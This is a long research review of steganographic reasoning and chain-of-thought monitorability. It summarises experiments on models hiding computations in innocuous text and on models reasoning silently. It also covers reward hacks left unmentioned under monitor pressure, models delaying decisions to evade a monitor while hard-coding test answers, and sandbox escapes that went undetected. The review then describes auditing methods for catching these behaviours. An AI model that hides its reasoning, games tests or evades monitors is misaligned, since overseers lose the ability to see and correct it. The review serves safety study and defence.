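The substitute letters in the coin-flip experiment evaded a monitor that only matched strings. To get past a monitor that understands what it reads, a model would have to compute inside text that appears to be about something else. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) call this *steganographic reasoning*, and they compared it with two simpler skills. One is the encoded reasoning that Skaf and colleagues studied. The other is *steganographic messaging*, where the model hides a value it already knows inside innocuous text but doesn't compute anything there. (The signal in CycleGAN's maps is closer to messaging, since the first translator received the whole photograph as its input.)

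Developers often monitor AI agents by reading their reasoning. If a model can do a task only by working through it in writing, and its writing shows no sign of that task, a developer can argue that the model isn't doing it. Steganographic reasoning would defeat this argument. Earlier experiments produced both simpler skills by training models against a monitor, which might suggest that the same kind of training would produce steganographic reasoning.

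### Two tasks in one answer

Schulz and colleagues gave each model a visible task, such as answering an ordinary question, and a hidden task of tracking a changing value. In the simplest hidden task, the value is 0 or 1, and each instruction either keeps it or switches it. The second is a running total that keeps only the remainder after division by 3. In the third, a shell game, a ball sits under one of five cups and each move rearranges the cups. While writing the visible answer, the model had to use a code to record the value after every step. It then stated the final value on a last line, which the researchers removed before the monitor read the answer.

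Most of the codes used the formatting of the answer and left its meaning unchanged, but one used choices that the visible task left open. The researchers tested messaging by putting the values in the prompt, so the model only had to record them. They tested encoded reasoning without the visible task.

The model did all of this in its answer, with its chain of thought switched off. Models have limited control over what their chains of thought contain, and the researchers didn't want to mistake that limit for an inability to hide a computation in ordinary text.

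The monitor, GPT-5-mini, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for anything that didn't seem to serve the visible task. Schulz and colleagues counted a score of 3 or below as covert. The monitor had no description of the codes, so a low score shows only that the text looked normal to a capable reader. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor with a description of the formatting codes could read them directly.

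### Prompting and reinforcement learning

The researchers first gave eight leading models a description of the code and two worked examples. In the messaging test, several combinations of model and code were both accurate and covert. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, recorded 87% of the values correctly with an average suspiciousness of 1.2. In the steganographic reasoning test, almost no combination was both accurate and covert. The models recorded the first few values correctly but the rest no more accurately than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few values internally and then wrote them down, which is only messaging. To get further, a model would have to read its own last value from the text and use it for the next step.

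On the shell game, no model gave better final answers with steganographic reasoning than with no written work. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the eight, did improve when it could use encoded reasoning.

Schulz and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 result from Zolkowski and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a changing value slightly better when told to hide its reasoning in its answer using a code, at about 75.5% against 72.1%. But the instructions for the code also explained the hidden task a second time, and the comparison prompt didn't. GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. Adding the extra explanation to the comparison prompt raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of them. Two models still did 4 or 5 points better with one of the codes, but their text didn't contain the encoded values. A better final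 answer is therefore poor evidence of hidden reasoning unless someone also checks the text.

The next experiments used reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. The reward rose with the share of values that a program could decode from the answer, and fell as the monitor rated the answer more suspicious. The runs on encoded reasoning in the given code had no monitor. In a second set of runs, the model designed its own code and a fresh copy of the model decoded it. The hidden task was the one with two possible values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

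| Skill | Accuracy with a given code | Accuracy with the model's own code |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded reasoning | Near-perfect almost at once | 98% within 100 steps |
| Steganographic messaging | Near-perfect in about 100 steps | 99% within 140 steps |
| Steganographic reasoning | 69% after 760 steps | 54–59% from step 100 to step 280 |

The 69% accuracy overstates what the model had learned. A model that recorded the first two of the five values correctly and guessed the other three would average 70%. The results nearly match this pattern, since the model was always right about the first value and close to chance from the third onward. The pressure to look innocuous can't explain the failure, because messaging faced the same monitor.

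### Fine-tuning on worked examples

The model may have failed under reinforcement learning only because it never happened to find the skill, so Schulz and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct examples. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to record 95% of the values correctly. "Over" marks runs they stopped before that point, with the final accuracy in brackets. Guessing gives an accuracy of 33% for the running total and 20% for the shell game.

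| Model | Running total, messaging | Running total, reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | over 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | over 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | over 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | over 19,000 (50%) |
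| Inkling | 1,000 | over 2,000 (36%) | – | – |

Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 steps. Steganographic reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging in the six cases where the model learned it, and it didn't reach 95% in the other five. Two of those five are weak evidence that the model couldn't learn it, because the researchers stopped Inkling, and Qwen on the shell game, after only twice as many steps as messaging had taken, and every successful run needed more.

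The learning was also sudden. On the running total, Qwen didn't get any full sequence of nine values right until step 4,300, and it stayed below 10% until about step 9,500. It then passed 90% within roughly 900 more steps. So a long stretch with little or no improvement doesn't show that a model can't learn the skill. This also applies to the 760 steps of reinforcement learning, although a step there is a different amount of training.

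### A task full of arbitrary choices

The results were completely different for one visible task, in which the model had to pack a bag with items of given weights and values by trying many combinations and keeping the best. The task doesn't determine which combinations to try, so the model's choices can carry information without looking odd.

With prompting alone, GPT-5.5 recorded all 24 values of a hidden sequence correctly. Its final answers were right 92% of the time, versus 46% when it could write nothing. The other eight models in this test fell to chance at some point in the sequence. With reinforcement learning, the small Qwen model went from chance to 100% on nine values in about 20 steps, and its average suspiciousness fell from 3.3 to 1.2.

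That run rewarded every hidden value, which no real training process would do. Schulz and colleagues therefore repeated it, rewarding only the final answer. They still reduced the reward when the monitor was suspicious. The small model stayed near chance for all 40 steps. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, about 11 times as large, reached 100% by step 30. It also learned to record all the intermediate values correctly, although nothing rewarded it for this.

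This is the most worrying result in the paper, but the prompt described the code, so the model didn't have to invent one. The model learned to compute in the packing choices, but it didn't fully disguise the computation. Its average suspiciousness score was 5.2 over the run and still about 4 at the end, above the researchers' threshold for covert text. The score was still falling when the researchers stopped training, so longer training might have brought it below the threshold.

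### How much fits into one forward pass

A language model produces each token in one *forward pass*, a single run through its layers. Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is hard because it puts too many jobs into the same pass:

| Skill | Read the last value | Compute the next value | Write it in code | Write the visible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steganographic messaging | – | – | yes | yes |
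| Encoded reasoning | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Steganographic reasoning | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Steganographic reasoning, packing task | yes | yes | yes | almost nothing to decide |

Models easily learn each partial combination of the four jobs, but doing all four at once may require internal mechanisms that models don't develop by learning the easier skills. Fine-tuning can eventually produce these mechanisms, while prompting and reinforcement learning don't. In the packing task, the model hardly has to think about packing when it writes the tokens that carry the code, so the task becomes something like encoded reasoning.

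Schulz and colleagues proposed this hypothesis but didn't test it. It fits the packing result well, but it doesn't obviously explain why gpt-oss-120B learned the shell game in 1,900 steps but still failed on the simpler running total after 10,000. The two tasks used different codes, which may explain the difference.

### Putting an error into the hidden values

A model might compute every value internally and write the code without using it. This is possible in the running total and the two-value task, because a network can combine all the inputs in parallel. The shell game makes it harder. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can track the ball internally for only a limited number of moves, though the theory doesn't establish whether ten moves is too many.

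Schulz and colleagues therefore changed one recorded value and let the model continue. Suppose the inputs to the running total are 2, 2 and 1. The correct values are 2, 1 and 2, because the model records each total as its remainder after division by 3. If the researchers change the second value to 2, a model that reads its own text computes 2 + 1 = 3 and records 0, while a model that recomputes the total from the inputs still records 2.

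In the two packing runs with reinforcement learning, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error. Guessing would give 50% and recomputing would give none, so both models mostly used the text, the second less consistently. When the researchers changed one of the first four values in Qwen's running total, between 2.5% and 45% of the later values followed the error, and the share rose with the error's position. When they changed a value after the fourth, 80% to 95% did. A plausible explanation is that the model can recompute a total over three or four inputs internally but has to read its text for longer ones. The unsuccessful runs also got no further than about three or four inputs.

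The other fine-tuned models were less clear:

| Model and task | Values that followed the error | Values that returned to the truth | Each, if values were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small, running total | 53% | 24% | 33% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, running total | 28% | 43% | 33% |
| Inkling-Small, shell game | 52% | 20% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120B, shell game | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, shell game | 32% | 31% | 20% |

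Inkling-Small used its text. Nemotron's results on the running total are close to random and lean towards recomputing, so its 95% accuracy on undisturbed text isn't good evidence of steganographic reasoning. Schulz and colleagues call the overall evidence "good, but not conclusive", partly because an error the model would never have made puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

In the packing run that rewarded every value, the answer to all three questions is yes, because the monitor found almost nothing odd, a reader with the code could recover the values, and the later values mostly depended on the earlier ones. In this case, unlike the others, the researchers told the model what to hide and how.

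### Capability when taught, and likelihood in deployment

Schulz and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what these models can learn, because the models had instructions, worked examples and frequent rewards. The hidden tasks were also far simpler than anything a misaligned model would need to conceal, such as a plan to copy itself elsewhere. If models struggle even under these conditions, they are unlikely to learn the skill by accident in ordinary training.

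The limit is less firm than it sounds. The codes may have been unusually hard to learn, and there may be an easy one that works in any text, though the runs in which models designed their own codes make this less likely. The researchers also tested frontier models only with prompts, because they had no budget for large reinforcement-learning runs on them. In the packing task, the stronger models were the ones that succeeded under prompting and under the sparse reward.

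None of this measures how likely a deployed model is to reason this way. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. That could be because models find it hard, because they can't control their chains of thought well enough, or because current training gives them little reason to hide anything. The experiments address only the first explanation. They also suggest that the skill would be easiest to use in the transcripts of AI agents, which are full of arbitrary choices such as variable names.

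### Hard problems solved without visible reasoning

If a model can do a computation without writing text, it doesn't have to hide that computation in text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

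The largest change is in silent problem-solving. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside test of the model without a chain of thought, covers a wider range of tasks and gives an estimate of probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the tests, so the researchers added ten imaginary harder tests and assumed it would fail them all. Without that assumption, the estimate for short-answer tasks rises from 19 minutes to 2.5 hours.

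Astra scored 77% on competition maths without written reasoning, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. Its accuracy at encoding hidden messages was 75%, compared with 74% for GPT-5.5, and both models scored 92% at decoding them. The hidden-message tests don't show whether Astra can reason steganographically, because they only test messaging. But the results suggest that its large gain in silent reasoning didn't come with a similar gain in steganography.

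Monitoring a model's text could catch steganographic reasoning, because the information is there for a better reader to find, but it can't catch reasoning the model does silently. In an intermediate case, the text helps the model but its content doesn't matter. For example, adding 500 counting numbers to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition maths by about 12 points, presumably because it gave the network more positions at which to compute.

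Silent reasoning also weakens the argument that if a model's reasoning doesn't mention something, the model isn't doing it. That argument applies only to tasks too long for the model to do silently, and the limit has risen from minutes to perhaps half an hour of human work. If the forward-pass hypothesis is right, a model that can do more in each pass might also be better at steganographic reasoning, but Schulz and colleagues didn't test Astra.

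### Reasoning that leaves things out

Reasoning in plain words can be useful and still omit something important, as in Yan and Hewitt's word-limit task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested open models on medical diagnoses that were too hard to make without written reasoning. The patient's sex strongly influenced the answers, but the reasoning, which used no code, almost never mentioned that influence. A monitor reading it would therefore miss the models' reliance on a protected attribute.

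Models are getting better at leaving things out on request. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought. By December, AISI found that recent models could omit specified content more reliably than earlier ones, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI told the models what to omit, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gives no figures for how often models omit things unprompted in ordinary use. The same article says that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

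AISI also tested a monitor that saw only a model's actions. It asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

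### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and penalties

Most of the growth in silent reasoning seems to come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their pretraining gives them a lower *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly they predict text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this link. This can happen without anyone penalising a model's reasoning, and developers are unlikely to give up better pretraining.

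Architecture can add to the effect. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its Astra model's chain of thought, according to documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) discusses speculation that Astra runs each token through the same layers several times, which would let it compute more before writing anything. The alternative explanation for the decrease is that Astra is more capable.

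OpenAI's March study found that models' control over their chain of thought fell quickly with more post-training (the training that follows pretraining), but Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models can increase that control. The results may differ because the studies used different models and training methods. Wang and colleagues also warn that control and silent reasoning are both imperfect proxies for monitorability.

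The effect of direct pressure on the reasoning is clearer, though the evidence is limited. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run with training on the chain of thought. During the run, the share of the model's reward hacks that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The pressure therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, but the quoted figures don't show whether the reasoning behind the hacks moved into the network, moved into disguised text, or was never needed.

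A smaller amount of pressure may do little harm. OpenAI once accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence mostly but not entirely reassuring. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can substantially restore monitorability in models that had lost it under pressure from a monitor. This training uses no feedback from a monitor, so it gives the model no particular one to evade.

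## Training signs that a feature is being hidden and not dropped

A training penalty can fall because a model has hidden a feature or because it has dropped it, so a developer who watches only the penalty can't tell which happened. For example, one language model responded to a penalty by hiding a feature, renaming the two sides of a coin, while another actually stopped cheating on arithmetic puzzles. Other records from the training run can help, but interpreting them requires some idea of when training favors hiding a feature over dropping it.

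### When hiding costs least

Suppose an attribute splits a population in half and helps with the task. A model that uses the attribute openly pays the penalty, and a model that drops it does the task less well. Hiding it also has a price, because the task classifier may not decode the hidden form perfectly. To compare the three, charge the model λ for every bit about the attribute that the adversary finds, which is 1 minus the adversary's loss in bits. (For a given λ, this differs from the earlier objective only by a constant.) With invented numbers, the totals are:

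| | Task loss | Bits the adversary finds | Total, λ = 0.05 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open use | 0.30 | 0.60 | **0.33** | 0.90 | 3.30 |
| Hiding | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.36 | **0.41** | 0.61 |
| Dropping | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

Open use has the lowest total until λ reaches about 0.11. Hiding is then cheapest up to 2.8, and dropping is cheapest above that.

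The result depends heavily on how much of the hidden signal the adversary finds. If it finds none, hiding gives a total loss of 0.36 at every λ, and no penalty is strong enough to make dropping the best choice. If it finds 0.5 bits, hiding is never the best choice, and the best choice changes directly from open use to dropping when λ passes ⅓. If a permitted substitute for the attribute let the model drop it and still reach a task loss of 0.35, dropping would beat hiding at any λ.

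This argument is only arithmetic on the loss, and nobody has shown that it holds for trained networks in general. Real models have many partial options, and how much each adds to the loss changes during training. But the argument fits the programming experiments of Jiang and colleagues, in which cheating persisted under a weak penalty but nearly disappeared under a strong one.

### Whether training can reach the hidden solution

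Even if hiding a feature is the easiest way to meet the training objective, training still has to find that solution. Under gradient reversal, a series of small updates must lead to the hidden encoding, while in reinforcement learning the model must first produce it by chance.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The equation relates the change to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, with reward taking the place of success in reinforcement learning. Take a trait that each output either has or lacks, and let p be the share of outputs that have it. In the simplest model, one training step changes p by

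step size × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Suppose the step size is 0.1 and outputs with a hidden encoding get 0.5 more reward. If half of the outputs contain the encoding, that share grows by 1.25 percentage points in one step. If 1% contain it, the share grows by only 0.05 points, and if none do, it doesn't grow at all. An encoding that starts in one in 10,000 outputs needs about 92 steps to reach 1%, and about 92 more to reach 50%. A developer could see no sign of the encoding during the first half of that process. Chance also matters a lot at the start, which may be why only one of the three coin-flip runs produced a working code.

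In the paper's toy model, a hidden quality determines the reward for each of a finite set of actions. Some actions also have a second trait that is correlated with quality but doesn't affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action had the trait, it couldn't spread, no matter how much reward it would have earned. So a way of writing can spread merely because it accompanies successful answers, and strange vocabulary in a model's reasoning isn't necessarily a response to the monitor.

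Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers checked it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking reasoning that starts out rarer can still take over if training is varied enough.

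If evading a monitor works the same way, training on many tasks would favour a general method of evasion over a substitution that works on only one. The name experiment of Skaf and colleagues makes this somewhat plausible, since their model learned to avoid names it had never seen in training. But this is still an extrapolation from seeking reward to evading monitors.

### A check on logged decisions

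For classifiers, one useful check needs only a log of the decisions and each person's group. Suppose the two groups are the same size and receive positive decisions at rates r₁ and r₂, with r₁ the higher. Someone who sees only the decisions can guess "group 1" for every positive decision and "group 2" for every negative one. This is right for a share r₁ of group 1 and a share 1 − r₂ of group 2. If Δ is the gap r₁ − r₂, then

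accuracy = ½r₁ + ½(1 − r₂) = ½ + Δ/2

The model computes its decisions from its representation, so the best attacker with access to the representation can identify the group at least as accurately as one that sees only the decisions. If the two groups' positive rates are 60% and 48%, the decisions alone identify the group 56% of the time. A training adversary with 50% accuracy has therefore failed to detect group information that is in the representation, and the developer knows this without training another classifier. The failure would be easy to overlook on a plot of the adversary's loss, because an adversary that used only the decisions would have a loss of 0.99 bits instead of 1.

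The log has to be large enough to distinguish a real gap from chance. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap of 12 points has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the guesser's true accuracy is probably between 54% and 58%. With 100 people in each group, the margin is about 14 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

The check is stronger with logged scores than with logged decisions. Two groups may have equal approval rates at the threshold in use and very different rates at another, and the formula works for any threshold. The developer should choose the threshold on one half of the log and measure the gap on the other half, because the largest of many gaps will look real even when all of them are noise.

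A gap proves leakage but not concealment, because factors such as different disease rates can produce one even if the network doesn't use group membership. Repeating the check among people with the same true label rules out different disease rates, although proxies can still produce a gap. The absence of a gap is much less informative, because a network can close it by using group membership.

### Six runs with the same penalty score

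A language-model developer can compare the monitor's score with what the model did. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short programming problems. The reward depended on one test that the model could see. The researchers hid other tests from the model and counted a program as a cheat if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. The main way to cheat was to write the visible test's expected answer directly into the program.

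A model can decide on that trick before it has done any reasoning, so the monitors checked for early decisions. They cut the reasoning off partway, had the model answer from there four times, and counted how often the answer matched its final program. One monitor did this at five points in the reasoning, and the other at just one, 25% of the way through. Before the monitors became part of the reward, both could distinguish cheats from honest solutions moderately well, with AUROCs of about 0.75 and 0.73.

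Zhou and Tao then trained three models against each monitor, changing only the random seed. The table shows the results after 120 steps.

| Training | Seed | Median monitor score | Cheats | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 1 | 98.4% | 0% |
| Monitor with five cuts | 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Monitor with five cuts | 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Monitor with five cuts | 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
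| Monitor with one cut | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| Monitor with one cut | 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| Monitor with one cut | 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

The median score was zero in every monitored run, whether the model cheated in 9% of its programs or in 94%. The average score did not reliably rise with cheating either. Among the runs with one cut, the model that cheated most had the lowest average, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 for the other two.

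The models that cheated heavily had learned to delay settling on an answer. In one run, all 128 responses opened with the same sentence about reading the tests carefully, and nearly all the cheating responses then hard-coded the visible answer. Because the general planning came first, cutting a response off early revealed no decision. The reward penalised only attempts that settled on an answer earlier than the average of eight attempts at the same problem, so a model that settled equally late every time avoided the penalty.

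This evasion isn't a code, and the cheat was easy to see in the final program. But it answers the investigation's first question, and the answer should worry anyone who relies on a low penalty, because the tester had stopped detecting the behaviour in all six runs, even though the behaviour was nearly universal in three of them.

All these runs used only a weak penalty for drift from the starting model. Zhou and Tao cite an earlier sweep that trained models against detectors of their internal activations. In that sweep, models behaved honestly once the drift penalty and the detector penalty were both strong enough.

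### The same training without a penalty

Most training signs are hard to interpret without a second run that differs only in having λ set to zero. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, the adversary's loss fell sharply when the penalty was off, but rose and levelled off when the penalty was on. This comparison rules out the possibility that the adversary never worked.

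When a model's written reasoning becomes harder to monitor, comparing it with a run that had no monitor reward can change the diagnosis. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) trained small Qwen models on programming problems, maths problems and tasks in the proof language Lean, with and without a reward for satisfying a monitor. In maths and Lean, the reasoning became obfuscated and the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the reward depended only on the task. Adding the monitor's reward made the reasoning harder to monitor in all three settings. A developer who had trained only with the monitor's reward would have blamed it for the whole decline in maths and Lean.

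The monitor still slowed the spread of cheating. The paper also reports that a measure of mutual information fell together with the monitor's accuracy while the model was learning to evade the monitor, so the measure may be a warning sign. Rewarding the measure itself during training kept the reasoning easy to monitor and prevented cheating, but the measure and the monitor's accuracy then stopped moving together.

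### Fresh attackers that pull ahead of the adversary

Newly trained attackers outperformed the training adversary on Elazar and Goldberg's tweet encoders. If a gap like this widens during training, the encoder may be moving information into a form the adversary can't detect.

The gap between the adversary's accuracy and a newly trained attacker's can also widen while the encoder is losing information about the feature. Suppose the adversary's accuracy falls from 68% to 50% and the new attacker's falls from 70% to 60%, where chance is 50%. The gap grows from 2 points to 10, even though the new attacker's lead over chance has halved. A developer should therefore save the encoder at intervals, train a new attacker on each saved version, and plot the attackers' accuracy, rather than the gap, alongside the same curve from a run without the penalty.

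The developer can find out why the adversary is behind by freezing the encoder and training the adversary for longer. If the adversary catches up, it was training too slowly. If it stays at chance while a different kind of classifier can recover the feature, the encoder probably encodes the feature in a form that the adversary can't detect. The information is present in both cases, but only the second requires a different type of adversary.

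Training many adversaries of the same type helps little. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) found that adversaries differing only in their random starting weights tend to learn similar things, so a group behaves much like one. The paper added a loss term that pushes them to learn different things. It also found that adversarial training greatly reduced leakage from the model's output but did little to reduce what a linear classifier could recover from the hidden layer. Testing only the output would therefore have made the removal look far more successful than it was.

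### Task scores that dip and recover

A dip and recovery in performance, like the one in Skaf and colleagues' name experiment, looks suspicious because a model that gives up a useful feature should do permanently worse.

The task score can also dip and recover when the model isn't hiding the feature. Any new penalty can disturb training for a while, and the model may learn to do the task without the penalized feature. A comparison run that applies the same penalty strength to an attribute unrelated to the task can estimate the disturbance. If the score dips and recovers there too, the disturbance is enough to explain the original dip.

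A better comparison is with the best score any model could reach without the feature. Developers can sometimes calculate that score, as with the tweets that had an 80–20 split. Otherwise, they can estimate it by deleting the feature from the inputs and training a new model. If the penalised model recovers to a clearly higher score, it probably still uses the feature. If it recovers but stays below that score, it may have either hidden or dropped the feature.

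This test works only if the deletion is accurate. If proxies for the feature remain in the inputs, the new model will score too well and the test will miss some hiding. If the deletion also removes other useful information, the new model will score too badly, and a model that recovered its performance without the feature will appear to be hiding it.

### Probe accuracy that rises with the penalty

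Lohaus and colleagues found that a stronger parity penalty made the protected attribute easier to recover from their face classifiers. Stronger adversarial training usually makes it harder to recover, so a rise in recoverability would be more surprising, and more worrying, in a model trained against an adversary than in one trained with a penalty on its outcomes.

When the penalty is on outcomes, the network needs to know group membership to correct for it, which explains the rise in probe accuracy without any evasion. Accuracy may also rise because the network represents the same information in a different form. If a flexible probe identifies the group 98% of the time at every penalty strength, while a linear probe improves from 90% to 98%, then the network has made the information easier to use without acquiring more of it. Training both probes distinguishes this change of form from a gain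 in information.

Another comparison run would assign people to groups at random and penalise differences between those groups. If a probe for the real attribute improves in this run too, the cause is a general effect of adding a penalty.

Each penalty strength also needs several seeds. In Elazar and Goldberg's single runs, raising λ from 1 to 3 increased race leakage on the balanced data but reduced gender leakage. With only one run at each strength, these could be opposite effects or noise. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* averaged its curve for penalty strength over ten runs.

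### Growing sensitivity to tiny changes

CycleGAN's second translator responded to fainter and fainter signals as training went on, as one would expect if the two translators were learning to pass information between them.

However, tiny changes can fool ordinary image classifiers too, and a network's output can become more sensitive simply because its weights grow during training. The natural comparison is the same network trained for the same number of steps without the tester. Suppose a fixed amount of noise changes the output five times as much at the end of training as at the beginning. If the increase is about the same without the tester, it is not evidence of hiding.

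Another run could add noise throughout training to make a faint signal unreliable. If the task score doesn't fall, the model didn't need a faint signal. If it does fall, the developer still has to rule out that the noise destroyed ordinary detail. One way is to add the same noise in a version of the task where hiding the feature has no benefit.

### Seeds that disagree

Large differences between seeds suggest that several solutions satisfy the objective about equally well, and some of them may hide the feature. In the toy problem with 100 random seeds, adversarial training rarely hid the group completely. Zhou and Tao's six runs also differed widely in how much the models cheated.

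Adversarial training is also erratic for reasons unrelated to hiding. *BLIND* (2022), which presents a method for reducing bias without demographic labels, reports that adversarial training was "highly unstable and impractical" when its researchers tried it, and that others had found the same. So the spread between seeds should be compared with the spread in an equal number of runs without the penalty. The most useful quantity to compare is one that the penalty can't influence directly, such as the share of programs that fail the hidden tests.

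This takes more runs than most experiments have. Zhou and Tao point out that even if all three runs with one monitor had turned out badly and all three with the other had turned out well, a standard test would give a p-value of 0.1. With four runs per monitor, a perfect split would give 0.03.

### Predicting what new runs will do

The researchers behind these five signs didn't choose a sign and a threshold in advance and then test them on new training runs. They mostly noticed the patterns afterwards, in runs whose outcome they already knew. Zhou and Tao did date the start of heavy cheating to between steps 40 and 96 in the three bad runs. But they wrote their rule for dating it after training, and the rule uses the hidden tests, so it identifies the outcome instead of predicting it. They also didn't keep the monitor scores from each step, which might have shown whether the bad runs looked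 different beforehand.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* comes closer to a prediction, since it compares an equation with the course of training in small language models. This works only for traits that researchers can measure. For a hidden feature, they would first need a tester that detects what the tester used in training misses.

A proper test would pick the threshold on one set of runs, apply it to another, and then intervene on the new models to find out which ones rely on a hidden feature. It would also have to count false alarms. Suppose that 10% of training runs lead to hiding, and that a sign appears in 80% of those runs and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, the sign would appear in 80 that involve hiding and 180 that don't, so more than two-thirds of its appearances would be false alarms. A developer could still use such a sign to decide which models to examine first.

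## How an auditor can test for a hidden feature

Warning signs from training can help an auditor choose which models to examine. The auditor then has to test whether the feature can be recovered from a chosen model and whether the model's decisions depend on it. The table lists the steps in order, with the access each one needs.

| Step | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Compare decisions across groups | Logged outputs, each person's group and preferably the correct labels |
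| Train new attackers | The model's internal states |
| Repeat this for earlier stages of training | Saved checkpoints |
| Erase the feature inside the model | The ability to change internal states while the model runs |
| Edit the input | The ability to run the model on chosen inputs |
| Alter an intermediate image or text | The ability to continue from the altered version |
| Look for proxies | The input data and each person's group, but not the model |
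| Retrain the model on a suspected behaviour | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model |

An auditor can start by comparing the model's decisions across groups, because this takes little effort and a gap between groups sets a minimum for how well the best attacker could recover the hidden feature.

### Training new attackers

Next, the auditor freezes the model and trains new classifiers to recover the attribute from its internal states. The auditor should train them on examples that weren't used to train the adversary, since adversarial training may have removed the attribute more thoroughly from the examples it used. The auditor also has to keep some examples out of the new classifiers' training for the final test.

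The data should include equal numbers of people from each group for each task label. With the 80–20 split from the tweet example, an attacker that detected only sentiment would identify the group 80% of the time. At least one attacker should also receive the correct label as an input, because some attributes can be recovered only when the label is known.

One type of attacker can miss information that another type finds. Parikh and colleagues used logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks as attackers. After they removed information about race from models that predict reoffending, logistic regression predicted race with an AUROC of 0.52 and the boosted trees with 0.56. The auditor should report the best score, but the best of several scores is partly luck. If five independent attackers all guess at random, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of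 at least one false alarm is 23%. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which allows each of the five only a 1% chance. Alternatively, the auditor can pick the best attacker on one half of the test data and score it on the other half.

The size of the test set determines how weak a signal the auditor can detect. Suppose an attacker's true accuracy is 53%, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of examples needed is

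n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47)) / 0.03)² ≈ 2,200

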